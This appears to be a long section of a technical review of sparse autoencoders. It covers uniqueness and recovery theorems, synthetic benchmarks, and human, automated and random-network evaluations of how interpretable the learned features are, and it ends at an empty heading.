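Like the squared requirement, this theorem requires correct strengths on every possible sparse input. O'Neill and colleagues contrast it with earlier proofs that an autoencoder whose weights start close to the true dictionary identifies the active features of randomly drawn inputs with high probability. The two kinds of result are compatible, and experiments must measure how large the gap is in practice.

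In their main experiments, O'Neill and colleagues generated data with 16 true features, 3 active at a time, in 8 dimensions. They first trained encoders directly on the true strengths, so that no dictionary had to be learned. Adding a hidden layer to the usual encoder raised its correlation with the true strengths by about 0.1. The gain was slightly larger with 1,000 features, 20 active at a time, in 200 dimensions. When the dictionary and strengths both had to be learned, sparse coding, which searches for the best strengths for each input, beat the usual autoencoder by about 10% on both the strengths and the directions. These are small problems with independent features, and the main comparison did not include TopK or JumpReLU.

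There is some evidence of a gap in a real model as well. On the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, the encoder with a hidden layer had a normalised squared error of 0.055 with 31 active features on average, compared with 0.061 and 36 for the usual encoder. However, lower error doesn't show that the features are closer to the true ones, and the stronger encoder may be using information that the language model cannot, as Bricken and colleagues feared.

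### When only one dictionary fits

A better encoder would help little if many different dictionaries fitted the data equally well. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) proved that an exact sparse dictionary is essentially unique under certain conditions.

In their theorem, an exact dictionary has k directions of length 1 and reproduces each activation vector without error from at most s of them, with no negative strengths. It must also satisfy the lower restricted isometry property. This means that there is a fixed γ above zero such that any list u of strengths, positive or negative, with at most 2s nonzero entries produces a vector at least γ times as long as u. No small group of directions can then nearly cancel out, so no vector has two different descriptions with s features or fewer. The three directions in a plane violate the condition for s = 2,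 because they add up to zero.

The remaining condition, richness, requires every combination of s true features to occur in some possible inputs. Within each combination, the features' strengths must vary enough that no finite number of lower-dimensional planes contains them all.

Now suppose that a competing dictionary has k′ directions, uses at most s′ at a time, reproduces the same vectors exactly and satisfies the same conditions on its directions and strengths. Then:

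- s′ cannot be smaller than s.
- If k′ = k and s′ = s, the competitor is the same dictionary, possibly in a different order.
- If k′ < k, then s′ ≥ 2s. A smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many features on some input.

Peng and colleagues explain the doubling with an example. People who usually see a tree next to a sidewalk could use one word for both instead of two. But to describe a tree on its own, they would need that word plus another for "no sidewalk".

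The proof starts from richness, which forces the span of any s true directions to lie within the span of some s′ competing directions. Each true direction is therefore a combination of certain competing ones. If s′ is below 2s, these combinations overlap so little that each true direction can be matched to a different competing direction, so the competitor has at least k directions.

For directions in general position, the penalty for leaving out features can be much larger. By a further theorem, which Peng and colleagues credit to earlier work by Sitharam, Tarifi and Wang, almost every choice of k directions in n dimensions gives

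s′ ≥ 1 + (n − 1)(k − k′)/k

as long as k and k′ are both greater than n. With 768 neurons and 16,384 true features, an exact dictionary with 10% fewer features would need at least 78 active features on some input.

The coloured shapes show how much the theorem depends on rich inputs. A dictionary of combined features, such as red square, has fewer active features than the true dictionary. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the inputs are not rich. Every shape has exactly one colour, and every feature's strength is either 0 or 1. If red and square could vary in strength independently, a single red-square direction would no longer fit the inputs.

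Real text does not seem rich in this sense. With 1,000 true features and 20 active at a time, there are more than 10^41 combinations, and many make no sense. For example, a letter cannot belong to both the Arabic and the Korean script. The theorem also concerns exact reconstruction, which sparse autoencoders never achieve on language models. Most importantly, it assumes that an exact sparse dictionary exists and gives no reason to think that a real network has one. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that readers might even take such a strong conclusion as evidence against this assumption, because autoencoders trained from different random starting points learn different features.

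### The recovery principle

Learned dictionaries are probably smaller than the true one, and their reconstructions are only approximate. Peng and colleagues address this case with a result that they call the recovery principle. From here on, k is the size of the learned dictionary, and the network has more than k true features. Let p_i be the share of inputs on which true feature i is active. Rank the true features by frequency, and let T(k) be the sum of these shares over all the features ranked below the k-th. The principle is that training recovers every true feature with

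p_i ≥ C·T(k)

where C is a constant that does not depend on the number of features. Recovery means that some learned direction has a cosine close to 1 with the true direction, and that some learned feature, with a suitable threshold, fires on almost the same inputs. As k grows, the dictionary should recover more and more true features, starting with the most frequent.

The proof relies on the following assumptions:

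- An exact sparse dictionary of true features exists and satisfies the conditions of the uniqueness theorem on directions and strengths.
- The learned dictionary satisfies the same conditions and uses the correct s.
- Its average squared error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible for its size.
- Exactly s true features are active on every input.
- For any two true features, the inputs that activate one of them include at least a fixed share on which the other is off.
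- Whichever features are active, their strengths spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, with no combination of strengths too rare or too common.

Even then, if frequencies fall as rank to the power −α, with α above 1, the guarantee covers only on the order of k^(1−1/α) features. For α = 2 this is √k, so a dictionary 100 times larger is guaranteed to recover only 10 times as many true features. In their own simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger proportion than this, and s did not have to be exactly right. They used AI to prove the final versions of the theorems and published proofs checked in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. They also tested predictions of the principle on two text-embedding models, and these held.

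Features that always occur together violate the fifth assumption, and language is full of them: every "Lily" is also a female word. For this case Peng and colleagues proved a separate version, in which each general feature has two specific ones that never fire without it. It guarantees that some learned feature fires on the right inputs for each of the three, but it does not guarantee the directions. If z_1 and w_1 belong to "female", and z_2 and w_2 to "Lily", then for any number λ

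z_1·w_1 + z_2·w_2 = (z_1 + λz_2)·w_1 + z_2·(w_2 − λw_1)

so the general direction can be moved in or out of the specific one without changing the sum. Feature absorption is the case λ = −1. If both strengths are always equal on "Lily", the general feature's new strength is z_1 − z_2 = 0, and it stops firing there without any reconstruction error. The theorem excludes this by assuming that the specific feature is sometimes stronger than the general one, because the new strength would then be negative. Whether the strengths in real models vary in this way is unknown.

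### A simulation with 3,200 true features

Simulations can test whether training finds features that are known to exist. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a space of n = 100 dimensions. They made each artificial activation vector by adding about 20 of these directions, with strengths that varied around 1. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder and gave each the right dictionary size, 3,200, and the right average number of active features, 20. Researchers who study a real model know neither number. For each true direction, they looked for a learned direction that had a cosine above 0.8 with it.

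In the first version of the experiment, all the true features were equally frequent. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for example, matched 3 of the 3,200. Yet these three had an explained variance of about 0.67, which many researchers would consider reasonably good. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its fixed quota of active features per input, which leaves training less room to find other solutions. The quota doesn't match the data exactly, though, because the number of active true features varied between inputs, with a standard deviation of about 4.5.

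In the second version, the feature frequencies had a long tail, as they seem to in real models. The most common features were active on about 1 input in 16 and the rarest on about 1 in 300,000. TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, with an explained variance of about 0.71. All four found mainly the most common features.

Those percentages count every true feature equally. With this distribution of frequencies, the most common 9% account for about 59% of all the times that a true feature is active, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. A dictionary that found exactly the most common 9% would miss 91% of the features but only about 41% of the activity. It could still give a rough picture of what a layer usually represents. It would be much less useful to someone looking for a rare but dangerous feature, because testing each recovered feature alone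 would show that it was correct without revealing that others were missing.

Explained variance, which measures the whole set of features, did not reveal the problem either. A rough calculation shows why. If a dictionary consists of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, unrelated to the true features, the closest direction to any given vector has a cosine of about 0.34 with it. Subtracting the right multiple of that direction removes about 12% of the vector's squared length. Repeating this on the remainder, for 20 steps in total, leaves less than a tenth of the original squared length. A careful search could therefore reach an explained variance above 0.9 with 20 active features, even though the dictionary contains no true features.

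The failure does not contradict the recovery principle, which assumes that the reconstruction error is close to the lowest possible. In the simulation, the true dictionary could reconstruct almost everything, but three of the four autoencoders left about a third of the variance unexplained. Training did not find the dictionaries that the principle covers.

### Whether the test was too hard

For this simulation, s·ln(k/s) is 20·ln(160), or about 101.5, and n is 100, so the test is close to the limit from compressed sensing. The formula leaves out a constant, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether a practical search would succeed. The vectors do contain enough information to identify the active features. Any 40 random directions in 100 dimensions are linearly independent, so two different sets of 20 features cannot produce the same vector. But there are more than 10^51 possible sets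 of 20, which is too many to try one by one.

The problem is harder still for an encoder that takes weighted sums. Suppose it uses the true directions as its weights and every active feature has strength 1. Interference then gives the readings a standard deviation of about 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features have a reading above 1, compared with about 10 of the 20 active ones. Only about 7 of the 20 highest readings come from active features. So even with the correct dictionary, the encoder would be wrong about most of the features it switched on. TopK's 99.9% is a score for directions, and the feature strengths it computed were probably much less accurate.

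Real autoencoders may face an easier problem. In the same paper, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B, where n is 2,304, with 80 to 320 features active. This puts s·ln(k/s) between 24% and 76% of n. The true numbers could be quite different, but the comparison is reason enough not to conclude that autoencoders find only 7 to 9% of a real model's features.

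The difficulty of the test does not fully explain why the other designs failed, because TopK found nearly all the directions in the same data. High explained variance also occurred alongside an almost complete failure to find the true features, which is a problem for that measure however hard the test is. TopK's lead is less certain. Korznikov and colleagues regard it as an artifact of the simple setup, because on a real model TopK did little better than controls with frozen random parts.

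Most earlier simulations were easier. The 2022 simulation by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had only twice as many true features as dimensions, while Korznikov and colleagues used 32 times as many. In the two experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, s·ln(k/s) was 63% and 39% of n.

### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger simulation that resembles language models in more ways. It has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average, so s·ln(k/s) is about 210, or 27% of n. The feature frequencies again have a long tail. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. Each feature in a tree has up to four more specific ones below it, which fire only when it does and never fire together. Weak correlations link features across the whole set. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) has since used the same data to check common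 evaluation measures against a dictionary of true directions.

The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that dictionaries for language models are always smaller than the true number of features. The frequencies fall so slowly with rank that several features beyond the 4,096th are active on a typical input. T(k) is therefore well above 1, and since no p_i can exceed 1, the recovery principle gives no useful guarantee here.

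Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score an autoencoder by pairing learned directions with true ones and measuring their cosines. They also use the F1 score to measure how well each learned feature detects the closest true feature. F1 combines precision (the share of firings that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that the feature detects), and a perfect detector scores 1. Matryoshka autoencoders did best on both cosines and F1, which reached about 0.88, although their reconstructions were poor. Allowing more active features raised recall and lowered precision in every design.

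They also trained a separate logistic regression probe on the correct answers for each of the 4,096 most frequent true features. Each probe is a weighted sum with a threshold, like one row of a JumpReLU encoder. The probes reached an average F1 score of 0.974, so at this level of sparsity the form of the encoder does not prevent good detection, even if the worst-case theorems hold for rare inputs. The autoencoders fell short because training without the correct answers produced different weights. With room for only a quarter of the true features, an autoencoder can lower its squared error by mixing several of them in one direction, especially if they often occur together.

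The benchmark also included matching pursuit, an autoencoder with a stronger encoder. It selects the feature that best fits the vector, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this with the remainder, like the search in the calculation with random directions. Of all the designs, it reconstructed the vectors best, but it matched the true features poorly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536 while keeping the features the same. With fewer dimensions, the true directions overlapped more, and the other autoencoders reconstructed the vectors less well. Matching pursuit reconstructed them better, evidently by using the overlaps, even as its match with the true features got worse.

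This seems to conflict with O'Neill and colleagues' finding that stronger encoders bring the learned features closer to the true ones, but the two experiments differ. O'Neill and colleagues mostly used dictionaries with enough features to represent all the true ones, which were independent of one another. A better search clearly helps when the right dictionary is already known. When the dictionary is too small and still has to be learned, the same search can make a wrong dictionary reconstruct the data well, which weakens the pressure to correct it.

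Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench and got a different ranking. With 20 active features, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest learned one was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not include TopK, ranked Matryoshka first. The groups used different training settings and scored matches differently, so the benchmark does not yet support a firm ranking of designs. In both sets of results, though, either the designs rank differently by explained variance than by true features recovered in at least some cases, or recovery is far lower than the explained variance would suggest.

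Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bar, because a design that fails even when every true feature is a direction is very unlikely to work on a language model. Their results weaken a common defence of sparse autoencoders, that they fail only where real features are not directions. But nobody knows how many features a real model has, how strongly they overlap or how they depend on one another, so the scores cannot be used to estimate how well real dictionaries perform. Researchers also have no list of a real model's true directions to compare with, so they have to judge a feature by the texts that activate it.

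## Rating one feature at a time by what activates it

Researchers usually judge a feature by running the language model on a large amount of text, recording where the feature is active and looking for what those places have in common. They write a short description, such as "Arabic script", and then test it. Bricken and colleagues distinguish specificity, which is how often the described concept is present when the feature is active, from sensitivity, which is how often the feature is active when the concept is present. These are the precision and recall that an F1 score combines, except that they are measured against a description because the true feature is unknown.

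The texts that activate a feature show how specific it is, but not which examples of the concept it misses. The feature for female words, for instance, did not activate on "Lily". To measure sensitivity, researchers need to find the concept in text without relying on the feature.

### Arabic script and base64

Bricken and colleagues built detectors for a few concepts that a program can recognise from the characters alone. For a string of tokens t, the Arabic detector computes

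log(P(t | Arabic) / P(t)) = log(P(Arabic | t) / P(Arabic))

which is positive when the string is more likely in Arabic script than in the dataset as a whole. They set P(Arabic | t) to 1 if every character belongs to the Arabic script and to 10^−10 if any does not. Some tokens contain only part of a character, and for these they used the share of occurrences that come from Arabic text. The score of a token is the highest value over strings of different lengths that end with it.

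Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the dataset, but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature fires. That share rises with the feature's strength, from 25% where it is barely active to 98% where its strength is above 5. Even 25% is almost 200 times the share in the dataset. Weak firings also have less effect on the output, because in a one-block model a feature's effect grows roughly in proportion to its strength.

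The feature does not fire on all Arabic text. In a random sample it missed five cases of "al-", the equivalent of "the", and when a character takes up two tokens it typically fires only on the second. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's strength and the detector's score was 0.74, which reflects both specificity and sensitivity. For two rare signals that are either on or off, the correlation is close to the square root of specificity times sensitivity, so a correlation of 0.74 and a specificity of 81% would imply a sensitivity of about 68%. The real figure may differ because the feature's strength varies.

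Wherever the main feature missed "al-" in the sample, another Arabic feature fired. The main feature also misses the first half of split characters, where a third feature fires. The dictionary therefore detects the script in both cases, but a test of the main feature alone would count them as failures.

The main base64 feature has a correlation of only 0.38 with its detector, even though it is quite specific to base64. Bricken and colleagues attribute this mostly to the detector, which treats base64 as random characters drawn from a set of 64, all equally likely. The detector therefore also responds to hexadecimal, which uses 16 of these characters but has its own feature in the dictionary. Base64 is also split among three features. The main one prefers letters, another fires on single digits, and the third fires on strings that encode readable text. In the dictionary of 512 features, a single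 feature seems to fire on all base64 text. A feature's sensitivity to base64 therefore depends on the size of the dictionary as well as on the network.

A detector can also be worse than the feature it checks. The detector for DNA sequences accepts only the letters A, T, C and G, so it fails when there is a space between two groups of letters. When Bricken and colleagues looked at cases where the detector and the DNA feature disagreed, the text was DNA in all but two of them. The correlation of 0.8 between the detector and the feature therefore understates how well the feature identifies DNA.

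### Concepts without a simple detector

Bricken and colleagues chose these features because their concepts are easy to detect, but simple rules can't be used to identify text about fantasy games or a particular bridge. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues therefore had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the texts that activated a feature matched its description, using about 1,000 activations for each of four features. The texts that activated a feature strongly all matched well. Those that activated it weakly tended to be about related things. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature also fired weakly on other bridges and San Francisco landmarks.

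This drift may occur because activation strength reflects the model's confidence, or how central an example is to the concept. It could also result from interference from other features, a badly learned feature or a slightly wrong description. Ratings of activating text do not distinguish between these explanations.

Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to test. It is hard to collect texts about an abstract concept without bias, and if a feature's meaning is narrower than its description, the feature will correctly stay inactive on many of those texts. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features in every language.

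Researchers can also correct a feature's description by testing it on inputs written for that purpose. Templeton and colleagues settled on "code error" rather than "typo" for one feature that fired on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a Python program. The feature did not fire on typos in English prose, but it did fire on correctly spelled code that divides by zero. They suspected that other features represent further kinds of error.

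### Weak activations and human ratings

A common shortcut is to read only the texts that activate a unit most strongly, which makes units look more specific than they are. Suppose a unit responds to 1,000 texts about court cases and 1,000 recipes. Its activation strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 10 on the court cases and from 0 to 6 on the recipes. The 400 texts with a strength above 6 are then all about court cases. Someone who reads the 20 strongest examples, or even all 400, will conclude that the unit responds only to court cases, although half of the texts that activate it are recipes.

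Cunningham and colleagues give a real example from the small model Pythia-70M. For one coordinate of its residual stream, apostrophes account for a large part of the strongest activations but very little of the activation at middle and low strengths.

Bricken and colleagues therefore divided the range of each unit's activation strengths into 11 equal parts and rated examples from each part separately. The rater, Adam Jermyn, was one of the paper's authors, but he did not know whether he was looking at a feature or a neuron. He described each unit based on the texts that activated it and the tokens it made more likely. He then awarded up to 14 points: 3 for his confidence in the description, 5 for how well the activating tokens fitted it, 3 for how well the output tokens fitted it, and 3 for how specific it was.

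Jermyn scored 412 activation ranges across 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, so he could not form a hypothesis about what a typical neuron represented. The group considered a feature quite interpretable if it scored above 8. Ranges of stronger activation fitted the descriptions better than weaker ones, which might mean that some feature directions are slightly off.

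A gap of 12 points is too large to attribute to one rater's taste, but the design has weaknesses. Jermyn may have been able to guess which units were neurons, because neurons are active much more often. On random text, neurons were inactive on 54% of tokens on average, and features were inactive on 88%. The ratings also left out the 460 features, out of 4,096, that were dead or almost never active, so the median of 12 describes only the features that are active often enough to study.

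### Automated ratings

Reading examples by hand is too slow for dictionaries with millions of features. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced a procedure in which language models write the descriptions and also test them. Cunningham and colleagues applied it to features as follows:

1. Take a fragment of 64 tokens from each of the first 50,000 lines of a public collection of web text. Record the feature's strength on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
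2. Select the 20 fragments that activate the feature most strongly. Show five of them to GPT-4, together with the numbers, and ask it to describe when the feature is active.
3. Give only the description to a second model, GPT-3.5, and ask it to predict the strength on every token of ten other fragments. Five of these activate the feature strongly and five are random.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual strengths. This is the automated interpretability score.

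A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the feature's activation, and 0 means that they are unrelated to it. The first five features in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The feature described as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55. The one described as "legal terms and court case references" scored only 0.19, so a description can sound sensible and still predict poorly.

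Most neurons get low scores on this test. In an announcement with the same title as the paper, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of its descriptions of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons scored poorly, and just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

Cunningham and colleagues compared their features with four other sets of directions in the residual stream of Pythia-70M, using 150 directions from each set. These were the stream's own coordinates (the counterpart of neurons), random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds directions at right angles to each other that capture as much of the variation as possible, while ICA looks for directions whose values are statistically independent. In the early layers, the features scored far higher than all four. Their advantage shrank in later layers, with ICA doing about as well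 in layer 4 and the features hardly better than the alternatives in the final layer.

The decline could mean that sparse autoencoders work less well in later layers, but the test itself could also cause it. Features in later layers may be more complex, and some are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them. One feature in the final layer fires inside parentheses and makes a closing parenthesis more likely. GPT-4's input didn't include such effects when it wrote the descriptions, and it is poor at finding patterns that depend on the next token.

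Mixing strong and random fragments also raises the scores, because it is fairly easy to tell text that activates a feature most strongly from text that barely activates it. When Cunningham and colleagues used only random fragments, all the scores fell considerably, but the features still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in the early layers.

Bricken and colleagues also made the test harder by having Claude predict the strengths on 60 examples of nine tokens each, drawn from the whole range of strengths. Twenty of the examples contained the tokens that activate the feature most strongly, but out of context. If a feature fires on "the" only in texts about machine learning, a description that mentions just the word "the" will lead to wrong predictions on these examples. The features again scored much higher than the neurons.

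They also tested whether the descriptions could predict which tokens a feature promotes. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns these scores into probabilities. In a one-block model, researchers can calculate from the weights which logits a feature raises. Claude read a feature's description and then judged whether each of 100 tokens was likely to come next. Half of the tokens were ones the feature promotes and half were random. Claude was right 74% of the time on average for features and 58% for neurons. Guessing would give 50%.

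This result is useful because the autoencoder's training never involves the weights that lead to the output. But the test is not independent of the output, because the model that wrote the descriptions was given the ten tokens that each feature promotes most, and the test used the next fifty. A feature that promotes many similar tokens could do well even if the description of its activating text was poor.

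### Descriptions as classifiers

Predicting a strength for every token takes a lot of compute, and most of those strengths are zero. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that a good description should instead work as a classifier that separates texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. In their detection test, a language model is given the description and a set of passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. In the fuzzing test, certain tokens in the passages are marked, and the model predicts whether the feature fires on them. A description that names the right word but not the right context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

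Scoring 100,000 features with the same open model costs about $590 by detection and about $680 by fuzzing, compared with at least $3,600 by the older method. The cheaper tests agree with human judgment about as well or better. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted a total of 700 passages. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.59 for detection and 0.60 for the older method.

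The new tests also showed a drawback of relying on the strongest examples. Paulo and colleagues scored more than 500 features, each on 100 passages that activate it (ten from each tenth of its range of activations) and 100 that do not. Descriptions based only on the strongest examples were concise and good at rejecting passages that did not activate the feature, but they missed many weaker activations. Descriptions based on the whole range caught more of these but were sometimes too broad to be informative. A test that used only the strongest passages would not have shown this difference.

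*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a median accuracy of 0.75 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing. Judgments based on a typical description are therefore wrong in about one case in four, compared with one in two for guessing.

Accuracy on an equal mix of active and inactive passages is a poor guide to how well a description would work on ordinary text. Suppose a feature is active in one passage out of 10,000, and its description matches every active passage but also 1% of inactive ones. On 100 active and 100 inactive passages, the description would be right 99.5% of the time. On ordinary text, about 99 of every 100 passages it matched would be false alarms.

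When Bricken and colleagues weighted their examples by how often each kind occurs in real text, many features' scores fell almost to zero. They did not consider the weighted score a better measure, because it rewards descriptions for predicting that the feature is off. But anyone using a description to search for a rare and dangerous behaviour would have to deal with examples at their real frequencies.

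### Where descriptions fail

There has been evidence since 2023 that a high automated score does not guarantee a correct description. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2's neurons by checking whether each neuron fires on all texts that mention the described concept and only on those. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates.

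Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation. The texts that activate it have no common theme that is easy to put into words, so a description based on them scored only 0.6 on detection.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, tried to distinguish bad descriptions from bad features. They asked three interpretability researchers to sort all 16,384 features of a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, using three machine-written descriptions of each feature. Each researcher reached a final verdict on 85 to 106 features in about two hours, and a classifier extended these verdicts to the rest. By this count, 45 to 51% of the features had a good description. Most of the others were noisy, meaning the texts that activated them had nothing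 in common, so a better description would not have helped.

These percentages are unreliable. Kim and colleagues compared the verdicts with a slower check of 233 features by one of the paper's authors and a language model. The F1 score, averaged over the categories, was 0.60 to 0.65 for the verdicts the researchers reached themselves, but only 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's verdicts, which cover almost all of the dictionary.

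In the same check, a rule that used automated measures without human readers classified 10% of the noisy features as noisy and 58% as well explained. The rule accepted average scores as low as 0.35 on tests where guessing gives 0.5, so a stricter rule might have caught more noisy features.

A researcher found one failure only by comparing two features. The first fired on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the second only on "state". Both descriptions were accurate, so each feature would have passed if rated separately. But the first seemed to fire on every word beginning with "sta" except "state", an arbitrary exception much like the missing "Lily".

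### Tests against human labels

Researchers can use human labels to find cases that a feature misses, because people assigned the labels without regard to any feature. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues used such labels in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (June 2026) to test dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features for two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They used one set of bird photographs, labeled for details such as the pattern on the breast, and one set of photographs of everyday scenes, labeled for the objects in them.

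For each label, Klotz and colleagues first looked for the single feature with the highest F1 score. They then built groups of up to three features, counting a group as active if any of its features was active. As in matching pursuit, they added one feature at a time, choosing each to match the labelled images that the earlier ones missed. They stopped early if another feature would not improve the F1 score.

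Groups of features matched the labels better than single features in all four autoencoder designs. As with the three base64 features, a concept can be present in the dictionary without having a feature of its own. But on the bird photographs, even the groups matched the labels much less well than a simple probe trained on them, so the activations contained information about the birds that the dictionaries did not isolate.

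Klotz and colleagues also tested whether matched features respond to the labelled property itself. They used an image generator to change only one detail of a bird picture, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one. Features matched to "spotted" should then switch on, and those matched to "plain" should switch off. With TopK autoencoders, matches to the labels improved with dictionary size up to 2,048 features, but responses to the edits peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. A feature can match a label because it tracks something that often appears alongside the property, such as a certain background, which the edited images can reveal but the labelled photographs cannot. These experiments cover only image models and small dictionaries, so nobody knows whether dictionaries for language models behave the same way.

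### What a high rating leaves open

A high rating shows that a description predicts when one feature is active, on the text tested and at the activation strengths sampled. The choice of text also affects which features researchers can rate. When Paulo and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens from one web collection, 15% of the features in a dictionary of about 131,000 never fired. On text closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1% never fired.

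Ratings do not show whether the set of features is complete. Cunningham and colleagues trained some dictionaries with fewer features than the residual stream has dimensions. These dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately than larger ones, but their features scored about as well, so the average rating did not reflect what was missing. The average also counts every feature equally, regardless of how much the network uses it.

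A rating also does not show that a feature is the right unit. Bricken and colleagues' small dictionaries contain many features that each fire on one token, such as a capital P at the start of a word, apparently every time it appears. Such a feature has almost perfect specificity and sensitivity. In larger dictionaries, many features replace it, each firing on the same token in a different context and having its own effect on the output. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the network had never learned a single feature for the letter, and that the small dictionary could not separate the narrower ones.

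Finally, a feature may reflect a pattern in the text that the network passes along without using. An autoencoder trains only on activations, which reflect the statistics of the text as well as the network's computation. Researchers can test whether the network uses a feature by changing the feature's strength and observing the output. They can also rate features from an untrained network in the same way, and some of those features score well too.

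## The same ratings for random controls and for raw neurons

A feature's rating is easier to judge next to the rating of something that should score badly. Researchers have therefore rated features from language models with random weights and from autoencoders with random parts. They have also rated the network's own neurons, because a dictionary is only worth training if its features are more useful than those neurons.

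### Language models with random weights

Bricken and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2023. They shuffled the weights of their one-block transformer, which keeps the same values but destroys what the model has learned, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the shuffled model. When they read through the features, most seemed to fire on a single token regardless of the surrounding text. The autoencoder for the original model, by contrast, had hundreds of features for "the" in different contexts.

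Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether automated scores would pick up this difference. They used Pythia, a family of public language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions:

- The ordinary trained model.
- The model as it was before training began.
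- A model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix it came from.
- The same, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the start) and the matrix that produces its predictions.
- The trained model with noise as its input. Each occurrence of a token gets a new random vector, so the same word never enters the model in the same way twice.

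Heap and colleagues expected the noise-input version to score no better than guessing. For each version, they trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream at several depths, with 64 times as many features as dimensions and 32 active per token. They sampled 100 features from each dictionary and used Llama 3.1 70B to describe them and to judge examples in the fuzzing test. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

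In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the results for the trained version and the three randomised ones overlapped, while the noise-input version stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one, and the gap narrowed with model size. Training the autoencoders on ten times as much data gave similar results in the two models where the group tried it.

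The scores also changed little with the quality of the dictionary. On the 1-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained a deliberately poor autoencoder with an expansion factor of 2 and only 4 active features. Its explained variance was clearly worse, but its features scored about as well as the usual ones.

### Why random networks have readable features

To find out what the scores were missing, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. They took the texts that activate a feature most strongly and calculated the share p_t of its total activation that falls on each token t. The spread is the entropy of these shares:

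H = −(p_1·ln p_1 + p_2·ln p_2 + …)

A feature that fires on only one token has entropy H = 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has H = ln 8, or about 2.1. The average entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones. The randomised models' features were therefore mostly about single tokens at every depth, as Bricken and colleagues had found by reading.

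The two studies therefore agree about the features and differ only in what they measured. Features that are easy to predict get high automated scores, and a feature that fires on one token is about the easiest to predict. For example, one feature in layer 12 of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fires on "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, simulators and running shoes. A description that just named the word would perfectly predict when the feature fires, even though the network has not learned to distinguish the word's meanings.

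Heap and colleagues also say that automated scores in the 2023 study distinguished the random model from the trained one. That would fit their own results, since the 2023 model was tiny and their gap was widest in the smallest models. Dictionary size may partly explain why the gap is wider in smaller models. With 64 features per dimension, the dictionary for the 6.9-billion-parameter model has about 262,000 features, or five for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary. The dictionary for the 70-million-parameter model has about 33,000, which is less than one per token. However, varying the number of features per dimension between 16 and 128 on a 160-million-parameter model did not change how the versions ranked.

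A random network can carry this information because each block adds to the token's embedding without erasing it. Even multiplication by a random matrix W keeps a sparse sum sparse. If x = z_1·w_1 + z_2·w_2 + …, then

Wx = z_1·(Ww_1) + z_2·(Ww_2) + …

which has the same strengths on new directions. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found signs that random MLP layers can also make their input look sparser than it was. They left open which effect matters more in the Pythia models.

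In the randomised models, the more different tokens a feature fired on, the worse its description tended to fit. The trained models differed in also having features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. Entropy alone would not identify these features, because those in the noise-input version also had high entropy but were meaningless. Unlike a high average score over a dictionary, a feature with both high entropy and a good score is evidence of something the network learned.

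### Autoencoders with frozen parts

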